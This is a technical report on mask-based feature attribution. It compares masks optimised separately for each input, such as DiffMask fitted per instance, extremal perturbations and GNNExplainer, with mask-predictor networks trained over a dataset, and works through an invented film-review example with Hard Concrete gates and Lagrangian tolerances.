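# Amortised and per-instance mask optimisation in feature attribution

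## Masks, erasure and faithfulness

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input according to how much it contributed. These parts, called features, may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution, the problem of splitting one prediction into contributions from separate features, from explanation in general, which also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals. The methods described here are post hoc, meaning that they are applied after training and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Below, f denotes this frozen model and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) an input with n features.

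Some attribution methods look for a mask, a choice of which features to keep, that leaves the prediction unchanged when the other features are removed. Researchers either optimise the mask from scratch for each input or train a small network to predict it, and the two procedures can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

### The masked input

A mask is a vector z = (z₁, …, zₙ) with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The value belonging to a single feature is its gate. Most models expect an input of fixed shape, so a method cannot simply cut a pixel out of an image; it has to put something in the pixel's place. That something is the replacement value b, which many papers call the baseline. The masked input x̂ then has the features

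x̂ᵢ = zᵢ·xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)·b

A gate of 1 leaves the feature unchanged and a gate of 0 replaces it with b. A gate of 0.3 produces a blend of 30% original and 70% b. Blends still carry information about the original feature, so De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, treat a feature as removed only when its gate is exactly 0. Their method, DiffMask, explains language models, where each xᵢ is an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model) and b is a learned vector of the same length. For images, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried an average colour, random noise and blurring for b. The choice of b can change the resulting mask.

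For example, a classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows made-up outputs for a few masks applied to the five-word review "a superb and moving film".

| Gates | What the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | a superb and moving film | 0.95 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | a *b* and moving film | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | a superb and *b* film | 0.94 |
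| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | a *b* and *b* film | 0.52 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | *b* superb *b* *b* *b* | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | *b* *b* *b* moving *b* | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | *b* *b* *b* *b* *b* | 0.50 |

The usual aim is to keep as few features as possible while the output stays close to the original. In symbols:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to D[f(x) ‖ f(x̂)] ≤ m

Here ‖z‖₀, the L0 count, is the number of nonzero gates. The divergence D measures how far the output on the masked input is from the output on the original, and m is the tolerance. DiffMask uses this objective. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) also use it in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, where the features are the edges of a graph. They explain that a tolerance is needed because the model is a smooth function, so even a tiny change to the input generally shifts the output a little, and requiring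 exact equality would rule out almost every mask.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common way to compare probability distributions. Its value relative to the original output is about 0.003 for the mask that keeps only "superb" and about 0.46 for the mask that removes both adjectives, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows only the first of these. The tolerance also excludes the empty mask, so the smallest possible count is 1, which can be reached by keeping either "superb" or "moving" alone. Each word is a sufficient subset, meaning a set of features that yields the original prediction when b replaces all the others. The objective does not favour either one.

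Preserving a prediction is a different task from destroying it. Fong and Vedaldi named the two the "preservation game" and the "deletion game", and wrote them as a pair of minimisation problems:

preservation: minimise λ‖z‖₁ − f_c(x̂)

deletion: minimise λ‖1 − z‖₁ + f_c(x̂)

In both, f_c is the model's score for the class c under study and λ sets the penalty for each feature. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the values, as a smooth substitute for counting the non-zero ones. The preservation game finds a small set of features that keeps the score high on its own, while the deletion game finds a small set whose removal lowers the score. On image classifiers, *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion generally gives the sparser explanation, because deleting the evidence for a class requires removing fewer pixels than must be kept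 to maintain it. In the film review, preservation gives the smaller set, because one adjective is enough to keep the label but both must be removed to lose it. Which game gives the smaller set therefore depends on how the evidence is spread over the input, and a set found by one game cannot substitute for a set found by the other.

### Erasure search and its cost

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, explained text classifiers by erasing dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words, and recording how the output changed. They also formalised the destroying version of the problem, which is to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, addressed the preserving version with input reduction, which repeatedly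 removes the least important remaining word and stops when the next removal would change the prediction.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite both papers for what they call erasure search, the search for the largest set of features that can be removed without affecting the prediction. This report uses the term in the same sense. Removing as many features as possible means keeping as few as possible, so erasure search solves the objective above separately for each input, with every gate restricted to 0 or 1.

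Erasure is attractive mainly because it guarantees that once b has replaced a feature, the feature's original value cannot affect the output. A small gradient or a low attention weight (the factor by which some networks scale one word's influence on another) does not guarantee this. Partly for this reason, as De Cao and colleagues observe, other researchers have used erasure as the ground truth for judging attribution methods. But the guarantee covers only the run on the masked input. The feature may still have played a part in the original run. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for assuming that it played none merely because the known prediction stays the same without it.

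The search also takes a lot of computation. Each feature can be kept or removed, so n features have 2ⁿ subsets, and testing each subset takes a forward pass, one complete run of the model. Five words have 32 subsets and 25 words have about 34 million. The hotel reviews that Li and colleagues studied averaged 120 words, which gives roughly 10³⁶ subsets. Starting with the smallest subsets and stopping at the first success is quick if one word is enough, but infeasible if thirty are needed. A subset's failure doesn't rule out the smaller subsets within it, because removing more words can restore a prediction that removing fewer had broken. Confidence doesn't fall steadily as words are removed, either. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a reading-comprehension model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with confidence 0.78. When they cut the question to the single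 word "did", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

De Cao and colleagues ran the exact search on a small sentiment classifier, a one-layer recurrent network, to see how close their own optimiser came to the true optimum. Even with this small model, they searched only sentences of up to 25 words, which covered 54% of the data. Exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the sets of other features it could join, also need 2ⁿ evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

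Researchers therefore use approximations. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second network to pick the words to delete, with a reward that fell as it deleted more words. Feng and colleagues estimated each word's importance from gradients and used beam search, which keeps several partly reduced sentences at each step instead of one. They could often cut an input to one or two words this way.

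The cheapest approximation is leave-one-out. It removes each feature separately and records how far the probability of the predicted label y falls:

score of xᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Removing one feature at a time takes n forward passes beyond the original one, but it fails when two features are redundant. In the film review, "superb" scores 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, and "moving" scores the same. Removing both lowers the model's output by 0.43. Discarding every word with a score under 0.05 would therefore remove both adjectives and lose the prediction.

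Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the fault with a two-input network. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. They call this saturation. The gradients are also zero, since the output is flat around that point.

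Recomputing the scores after every removal partly fixes the problem. Once "moving" is removed, the score of "superb" jumps to 0.42, and input reduction will keep it. But which word survives then depends only on which was removed first, and the final mask does not show that the other word played any role. Scores can also change sharply between steps. In another question from Feng and colleagues, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step of the reduction and the least important at the third, although only one word had been removed in between.

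### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a search returns "superb" as the whole explanation for the film review's label. Most readers would find that plausible, but the model may have reached the label another way.

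An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A text generator trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible output, but nothing ensures that this output reflects how the model it is supposed to explain works. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In this situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because it invites unwarranted trust.

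The question reduced to "did" looks like the opposite case. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers such reduced questions, and the workers' F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) dropped from about 81 to 32, while the model's answers stayed the same by construction. The result shows that the reduced questions make no sense to people, but not whether the model used the other words when they were present.

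Many language datasets include human rationales, which are passages that annotators marked as the reason for the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg give two arguments against grading a mask by its overlap with these rationales. The first is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they cannot supply the right answers in advance. The second is that human labels reflect what a model *should* do, whereas an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

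De Cao and colleagues add that the purpose of attribution is often to find a model's defects, which tend to lie where the model does not behave like a person. If the review classifier had learned to call any text with the word "film" positive, a faithful mask would keep "film". An annotator would mark "superb" and "moving" instead, so the mask would score zero for overlap. Human labels are still useful for checking whether a model relies on the same cues as people, and De Cao and colleagues compared their masks with word-by-word sentiment annotations for this purpose. They presented this as a test of plausibility only.

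Tests that involve only the model avoid this problem but have their own limits. Two common ones are sufficiency, which measures how well the prediction holds up on the highest-ranked features alone, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far it falls when those features are missing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume different parts of the input contribute independently, which is false even for a pair of redundant adjectives. An optimiser that searches for a small set of features that leaves the output unchanged will also produce masks that do well on sufficiency whether or not they are faithful, because sufficiency is what it optimised.

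Firmer evidence requires tasks simple enough for researchers to work out independently which features the model must have used. De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues both built artificial tasks for this purpose. Even on these tasks, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must depart from it on some inputs, which makes it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than to look for one that never fails.

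A researcher can optimise a mask per instance, adjusting its gates for one input and starting afresh with the next, as Fong and Vedaldi did for images. Alternatively, the researcher can amortise the optimisation by training a mask predictor, a small network that outputs a mask for any input, over a whole dataset. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the predictor must be trained first but then produces each new mask in a single forward pass.

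## Optimising a separate mask for each input

A per-instance run fits a mask to one input by gradient descent. The model stays frozen while the optimiser adjusts one free parameter per feature, which controls how far that feature's gate opens. De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues built their methods around trained mask predictors, but both groups also ran versions that fit the gate parameters directly to each example. Researchers continue to propose per-instance methods, such as MaRC in 2025 and SEAMS in 2026.

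### One run from start to finish

For the five-word film review, a run has five gate parameters, γ₁ to γ₅, and a weight λ that enforces the tolerance. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original review and store its output, a probability of 0.95 for "positive".
2. Set all five gate parameters to a high value, so that every gate starts open.
3. Draw a value for each gate, partly at random, and build the masked input x̂.
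4. Run the model on x̂. Compute the divergence from the stored output and the expected number of open gates.
5. Backpropagate through the frozen model to find how each γᵢ affects these two quantities, and change each γᵢ slightly so as to lower their weighted sum.
6. Raise λ if the divergence exceeded the tolerance, and lower it otherwise.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, typically some hundreds of times. Read the mask off the final parameters and then discard them.

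With all gates open, the masked output matches the original, and the run can then remove features as long as the output stays within the tolerance. Two groups that trained mask predictors with the same kind of gate describe an open start as essential for learning. De Cao and colleagues started the parameters at about 5, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues shifted theirs by 2. Image methods have used other starting points. Fong and Vedaldi began by blurring a circle at the centre of the image, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop in score from blurring the whole image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a "generation game" that starts from an image with no evidence for any class and adds evidence back step by step.

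### Gates that can reach exactly zero

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter using the derivative of the objective, but the L0 count provides almost no usable derivative. Moving a gate from 0.40 to 0.39 leaves the count unchanged, while moving it from 0.001 to 0 lowers the count by one, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at 0. The sigmoid function σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) would give smooth gates between 0 and 1, but it never reaches 0, so it cannot fully remove a feature.

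Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, met the same problem when they tried to remove unneeded weights from a network during training. Their solution, the Hard Concrete gate, draws a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and transforms it in three steps:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

s̄ = s·(r − l) + l

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

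The first line gives a random value between 0 and 1. The location γ is the free parameter, and a higher γ makes high values more likely. The temperature τ controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The second line stretches the value to the wider interval [l, r], where l is below 0. The third clips the result to [0, 1], so every value below 0 becomes exactly 0.

DiffMask uses τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1.0. With γ = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.5, which the stretch turns into 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the gate is 0.4. A draw of u = 0.3 gives s ≈ 0.014 and a stretched value of about −0.18, which clips to 0. A draw of u = 0.7 gives a gate of about 0.98. Over many draws at this location, 42% are exactly 0, 38% lie above 0.9 and only 20% fall in between. (The appendices to DiffMask and to Schlichtkrull and colleagues' paper print the stretch with l and r swapped, under which a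 high location would close the gate. The direction given here is that of Louizos and colleagues, and *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same one.)

A single draw may be 0 or not, but the chance that it differs from 0 is a smooth function of the location:

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ − τ·log(−l/r)) = σ(γ + 0.322)

The expected L0 count is the sum of these chances over all features, and gradient descent can minimise it. The table shows the chance for four locations. Its last column gives the fixed gate value that Louizos and colleagues use after training, which they compute by stretching and clipping σ(γ) without noise.

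| Location γ | Chance that the gate is not 0 | Gate without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.16 | 0 |

De Cao and colleagues report the middle column as the feature's attribution score because only a gate of exactly 0 counts as removal. Louizos and colleagues set the upper limit r to 1.1, and a limit above 1 makes some gates exactly 1. De Cao and colleagues set r to 1.0 because they only needed to separate 0 from all other values.

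The divergence also has to provide a gradient with respect to γ. The reparameterisation trick makes this possible by putting all the randomness in u. Once u is drawn, z is a deterministic function of γ, so the optimiser can compute the gradient through the model and the gate. A draw that clips to 0 provides no gradient through this route, because a tiny change in γ would leave it at 0. Draws between 0 and 1 still do, and the expected count has a gradient at every location.

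Louizos and colleagues considered three alternatives. REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, estimates the gradient only from sampled masks and their scores, and its estimates vary widely from sample to sample. The straight-through estimator uses hard 0-or-1 gates but ignores the jump between 0 and 1 when it computes the gradient, so the gradient is biased. The plain concrete distribution, which corresponds to the first of the three lines above, never produces an exact 0.

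De Cao and colleagues compared Hard Concrete gates with REINFORCE, fitting both to each sentence separately, on the small sentiment classifier for which they could run the exact search. At similar sparsity, the Hard Concrete gates found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences and REINFORCE for 9%. The Hard Concrete masks also overlapped more with an optimal mask, with a word-level F1 score of about 81 against 74. Gradient descent is therefore a fair approximation to erasure search, although it usually missed the exact optimum even on this small model.

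### Holding the prediction within the tolerance

The objective asks for the fewest open gates subject to a limit on the divergence, but gradient descent minimises a single number and has no direct way to respect a limit. De Cao and colleagues and Schlichtkrull and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

max over λ, min over γ:  E[‖z‖₀] + λ·(E[D] − m)

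E denotes the average over random draws of the gates. The optimiser changes the locations to lower the expression and changes λ to raise it. The derivative with respect to λ is E[D] − m, so λ grows while the average divergence exceeds the tolerance m and shrinks towards 0 while it is below m.

In the film review example with m = 0.05, the empty mask has a divergence of about 0.49, and the mask that keeps only "superb" has a divergence of about 0.003. At λ = 1, the empty mask's loss is 0 + 1 × (0.49 − 0.05) = 0.44 and the one-word mask's loss is 1 + 1 × (0.003 − 0.05) ≈ 0.95, so the optimiser favours deleting everything. That breaks the tolerance, so λ rises. At λ = 3, the losses are about 1.33 and 0.86, so the optimiser favours the one-word mask. The two losses are equal at a λ of about 2.

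A fixed λ must be chosen in advance, but the right value differs between inputs and models. Treating λ as a multiplier adjusts it during the run, so the researcher sets only m, the largest acceptable change in the output. No single m suits every model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used 0.03 for all their tasks, while De Cao and colleagues used 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. In the film review, the empty mask would satisfy a tolerance of 0.5. The gates are random during the run, so the limit applies to the average divergence, and individual draws may exceed it.

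### Weighting or fixing the size of the mask

The main per-instance methods share the loop described above but use different objectives for the model's output and different penalties on the mask.

| Method | What the gates act on | What the run asks of the output | Penalty or limit on the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMask, fitted per instance | words or hidden states | divergence within a tolerance | expected number of open gates |
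| Meaningful perturbations | image regions | a high class score, or a low one for deletion | sum of gate values, roughness |
| Extremal perturbations | image regions | the highest possible class score | fixed area, guaranteed smoothness |
| GNNExplainer | edges and node features of a graph | a high probability for the label | sum of gate values, indecision |
| Per-Sample Bottleneck | hidden activations | a high probability for the label | information let through, in bits |

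Fong and Vedaldi's method, meaningful perturbations, doesn't use random gates. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that it replaces the binary mask and L0 count with a continuous mask and an L1 penalty. Two gates at 0.5 have the same L1 penalty as one gate at 1, but twice the L0 count. An L1 penalty can therefore leave many features partly visible.

Fong and Vedaldi found that a mask optimised pixel by pixel exploits quirks of the network. In one case the mask drew sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to remove. They added three safeguards to the deletion game:

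minimise λ₁‖1 − z‖₁ + λ₂·TV(z) + E[f_c(x̂)]

The total variation TV(z) sums the cubed differences between neighbouring gates, which penalises ragged masks. The average E is taken over small random shifts of the image relative to the mask, so the mask cannot depend on exact pixel positions. As a third safeguard, the method optimises a coarse grid of 28 × 28 gates and enlarges it to image size, which leaves 784 free parameters instead of about 50,000. A run took 300 updates. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted the approach to time series in 2021 with DynaMask. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes DynaMask as a preservation game whose mask has a time dimension and in which data can be removed by blurring along time, among other ways.

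Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the weighted sum itself. A class score, an area and a measure of roughness have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ produce different masks, and nothing in the method shows which to prefer. Their alternative fixes the share a of the image that the mask may keep and looks for the best mask of that size:

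maximise f_c(x̂) subject to ‖z‖₁ = a·n, with z chosen from a family of smooth masks

To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the gate values and compare them with those of a mask of that size containing only 0s and 1s. Suppose a mask over five features should keep two, so the sorted target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with gates 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.8 and 0.2 sorts to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.10. It is zero only when exactly two gates are 1 and the rest are 0, so it fixes the size and also pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. The weight on the penalty is so large (300, doubled twice during the run) that its exact value hardly affects the result.

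They then repeat the search for several areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, and pick the smallest mask whose score reaches a chosen threshold, by default the score of the whole image. They call this mask extremal because no smaller one reaches the threshold, so it also describes how the model responds to all smaller masks. This holds only if the optimiser found the best mask at every size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee, and a search over six areas can locate the smallest mask only roughly. At 1,600 updates per area, six areas take 9,600 updates for one image.

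A porcupine photograph masked to keep about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image did. A preservation game that maximises the class score favours such a mask, but a divergence penalises changes in both directions. If a mask raised the film review's probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the divergence would be about 0.04. This is within the tolerance of 0.05 but worse than the divergence of 0.003 for a mask that lowers the probability to 0.93.

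### Soft masks for the edges of a graph

A graph neural network makes predictions about data such as molecules or social networks by passing messages along the edges between nodes. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small subgraph and a small set of node features that account for a prediction. It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Because the model is fixed, the subgraph that maximises mutual information is the one that gives the most certain prediction when it is the model's only input.

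To avoid searching through every subgraph, Ying and colleagues treat each edge as present with some probability and minimise the average uncertainty over random subgraphs. Instead of averaging over many runs of the model, they then run it once on the average graph. If a graph has two edges, each present half the time, a random subgraph contains none, one or both of them, while the average graph contains both at half strength. They cite Jensen's inequality to claim that the uncertainty on the average graph is an upper bound on the average uncertainty. If uncertainty is a convex function of the graph, the inequality makes it a lower bound, so minimising it would not ensure that the average is low. They acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, and they justify the step by the good explanations it produced in their experiments.

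In practice, the method multiplies the adjacency matrix A, which records the edges of the graph, by a matrix of sigmoid gates and minimises

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + size penalty + entropy penalty

where M holds one free parameter per edge and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The size penalty sums the mask values. The entropy penalty is highest for a gate of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it discourages half-open gates. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses the first term for a model that adds up a separate contribution from each edge and passes the total through a sigmoid. The term is then lowest when the subgraph contains every edge with a positive contribution and no others. In that setting, any further pruning of helpful edges must come from the size penalty.

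Sigmoid gates never reach exactly zero, so Ying and colleagues remove the edges with low values after optimisation. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes a similar procedure for graph explainers in general: they optimise a mask by gradient descent and keep the k edges with the highest values. The final subgraph therefore differs from the graph the model processed during optimisation. An edge with a gate of 0.3 still contributes at 30% strength, so cutting it afterwards may change the prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that such soft gates cannot guarantee that the discarded edges have no effect. Hard Concrete gates reduce the problem because the model already runs with some gates at exactly zero during optimisation.

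### Adding noise instead of removing features

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mask the activations at an intermediate layer of an image classifier instead of the pixels. Their Per-Sample Bottleneck mixes each activation h with random noise ε:

ĥᵢ = zᵢ·hᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)·εᵢ

The noise has that activation's usual mean and variance, which keeps the input to later layers within its normal range. These statistics come from other images, so only the mask is specific to the input image.

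The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of ĥᵢ and that of pure noise, which measures how much information about the activation remains. It depends on the activation as well as on the gate. For a gate of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.64 bits if the activation is one standard deviation from its mean and about 1.18 bits if it is two. An L0 or L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. The full objective is the classification loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight β. If β is too high, the optimisation discards all the information and the probability of the correct class falls to 0.

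Each gate is a sigmoid of a free parameter that starts at 5, so the gates begin at about 0.993. Schulz and colleagues made only 10 updates, each using 10 copies of the image with different noise, which took 100 forward passes. De Cao and colleagues used 500 updates when they adapted the method to text. Schulz and colleagues also blurred the mask during optimisation, because pooling layers and convolutions with large strides skip parts of their input, and an unblurred mask overfits to the resulting grid.

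After optimisation, the model usually assigned the target class a probability close to 1. Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise had removed only evidence against the class. The explanation may therefore describe a more confident prediction than the model's original one.

Summing the information estimates over the channels at each position gives a heatmap in bits. The calculation treats the activations as independent, which they generally are not, but this can only overestimate the information that passes through. A region that scores zero is therefore unnecessary for the prediction in the noisy run, though Schulz and colleagues note that information from such a region "might still be used when no noise is added".

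## Training one mask predictor over a dataset

A per-instance run ends with gate parameters that fit one input and no other. Amortisation replaces those parameters with the output of a function g, the mask predictor, and trains the weights φ of that function over a whole dataset. If J(γ; x) is the objective for input x with gate parameters γ, the two procedures solve these problems:

per instance: minimise J(γ; x) over γ, separately for each x

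amortised: minimise Σₓ J(g_φ(x); x) over φ, where the sum runs over the dataset

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) presents the two objectives for image masks side by side. They differ only in what the optimiser may change. Once trained, the mask predictor g gives the gate parameters for any input, including inputs outside the dataset, with no further gradient steps.

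During training, the optimiser still backpropagates through the frozen model to find how each gate parameter γᵢ affects the objective. A per-instance run then changes γᵢ itself. Amortised training applies the chain rule once more, from γᵢ to the weights:

∂J/∂φ = Σₓ Σᵢ (∂J/∂γᵢ)·(∂γᵢ/∂φ)

Training therefore updates the same weights for every feature of every input. In the film review, a per-instance run can close the gate on "moving" and leave "superb" open without affecting anything else. A mask predictor can treat the two words differently only if its inputs for them differ, and the change in φ that closes the gate on "moving" will also lower the gates of similar words in other reviews.

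Schlichtkrull and colleagues use "amortisation" to mean this shared training combined with a restriction on what the predictor may read. Other mask predictors don't have this restriction, so below the word means only the shared training.

### A network that masks images

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a mask predictor for image classifiers at about the time that Fong and Vedaldi published their per-instance method. Their objective combines the preservation and deletion games:

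J = λ₁·TV(z) + λ₂·mean(z) − log f_c(x̂) + λ₃·f_c(x̃)^λ₄

Here x̂ is the image under the mask z, and x̃ is the image under the inverted mask 1 − z. The first two terms favour smooth and small masks. The third is low when the classifier gives class c a high probability from the kept region, and the last is low when it gives c a low probability from the rest of the image. The exponent λ₄, set to 0.3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, increases the benefit of lowering this second probability when it is already small. With λ₃ = 5, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the last term by about 0.63, compared with 0.045 without the exponent.

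This objective can also be optimised for one image at a time. Dabkowski and Gal train a network instead because, they say, a separate optimisation normally takes more than 100 iterations and produces blurry masks that overfit to the image.

Their predictor has a U-Net architecture. It shrinks the image to a coarse map of features, then enlarges the map step by step, adding back finer detail at each scale. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with frozen weights. The predictor also receives a class selector, which specifies the class to explain. At the coarsest scale, a filter compares the features at each position with a learned vector for that class and weakens the features wherever they do not match. A photograph of a cat and a dog can therefore have one mask for "Egyptian cat" and another for "beagle".

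When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct label, the network learned to ignore the class selector and mask the dominant object. They therefore supplied a fake class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases, so the network could lower its loss only by returning an empty mask. To keep the network from adapting to one way of removing evidence, they filled the removed regions with a blurred copy of the image half the time and with a random colour and added noise the other half.

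Dabkowski and Gal used 250,000 ImageNet images to train a separate predictor for each of three classifiers. A trained predictor processes more than 100 images a second without the classifier. But its mask depends only on the image and the chosen class, so if the classifier processes a particular image in an unusual way, the predictor cannot use the classifier's internal states to detect this.

Phang and colleagues gave their predictor the classifier's hidden activations but not the label. They then trained new predictors that received activations from only some of the five main blocks of a ResNet-50 classifier. They scored the masks by localisation error, the percentage of images for which a box around the mask failed to match a human annotator's box around the object. For a fixed classifier, the error was 48.2% when the predictor used only the earliest block, 37.9% with only the last block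 and 36.1% with the last two. Because the reference boxes came from humans, these figures measure plausibility, but they also show that the later layers hold most of the information a predictor needs to find the object.

### DiffMask: a vote from every layer

DiffMask also reads the hidden states of the model it explains, but only up to a chosen layer ℓ. The researcher can then ask which words the model could already do without at that depth. One training pass on the film review goes as follows:

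1. Run the frozen model on the original review. Store its output and its hidden states h⁽⁰⁾ to h⁽ˡ⁾, where h⁽⁰⁾ holds the word embeddings.
2. At each of these layers, feed each word's state to that layer's own small classifier. The classifier outputs a location γ, and a Hard Concrete gate at that location gives a random vote between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each word's votes across the layers to get its gate zᵢ.
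4. Build the masked input x̂ from the gates and the replacement value b.
5. Run the model again on x̂ and compute the divergence from the stored output.
6. Backpropagate, then update the classifiers, b and the multiplier λ. Go on to the next review.

De Cao and colleagues compute the location for word i at layer k as

γᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = 10·tanh(NN⁽ᵏ⁾([xᵢ; hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾])) + c⁽ᵏ⁾

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end, NN⁽ᵏ⁾ is a network with one hidden layer, and c⁽ᵏ⁾ is a learned constant that starts at 5. Each classifier reads only the word's embedding and the same word's state at layer k. It can still take context into account at higher layers, because each layer of a transformer such as BERT, the language model that De Cao and colleagues studied, mixes information from the other words into each word's state. At the embedding layer this mixing has not begun, so the classifier has to judge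 "superb" without knowing that "moving" is also present.

Step 3 multiplies the votes, so a single vote of 0 removes the word. The votes are drawn independently, so the probability that a gate is open is the product of the probabilities that each of its votes is nonzero. The table shows an example for one word, with made-up locations and DiffMask's Hard Concrete settings.

| Layer | Location γ | Chance that this vote is not 0 | Chance that the gate is open at this depth |
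|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

For a fixed set of classifiers, the values in the last column cannot increase with depth. Each value is the word's attribution score when the researcher sets ℓ to that layer, so plotting the values for every layer shows roughly when the word becomes unnecessary. In one example with a 24-layer question-answering model, the passage named four places where two football teams had practised or stayed. The classifiers kept the hotel name "Santa Clara Marriott", which was irrelevant to the question, until somewhere between layers 13 and 16.

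DiffMask trains the replacement vector b together with the classifiers and uses the same one for every word of every input.

Sharing also changes the meaning of the tolerance. De Cao and colleagues state the limit D ≤ m for each input in the dataset, but the objective they optimise has one multiplier for all of them:

max over λ, min over φ and b:  Σₓ (‖z‖₀ + λ·(D − m))

Here λ stops rising once the average divergence over the dataset falls to m. With m = 0.05, a review with a divergence of 0.01 can offset another with 0.09. In a per-instance run, λ depends on the divergence for one input, so it enforces the limit for that input. To make sure a trained predictor meets the limit for a particular input, a user has to run the model on the masked input and check the divergence.

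On average, the masks preserved the sentiment model's behaviour. Its F1 score on the validation set was 37.9% without masking and 38.3% when DiffMask removed 46.3% of the input tokens (the words and word pieces that BERT processes). De Cao and colleagues also trained the predictor five times from different random starts, and the input attributions varied with a standard deviation of 0.05.

### Masking hidden states

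A word can be unnecessary as an input even though the model relies on the state it computes at that word's position. De Cao and colleagues built a variant of DiffMask for this case. At layer ℓ, a classifier reads each state and outputs its gate:

ĥᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾·hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + (1 − zᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)·b⁽ˡ⁾

The model then recomputes only the layers above ℓ. Each layer has its own replacement vector b⁽ˡ⁾ because states at different depths have different typical values. The variant does not multiply votes across layers, and its classifiers do not take the word's embedding as input. It is meant to test whether a state's usefulness can be predicted from the state itself.

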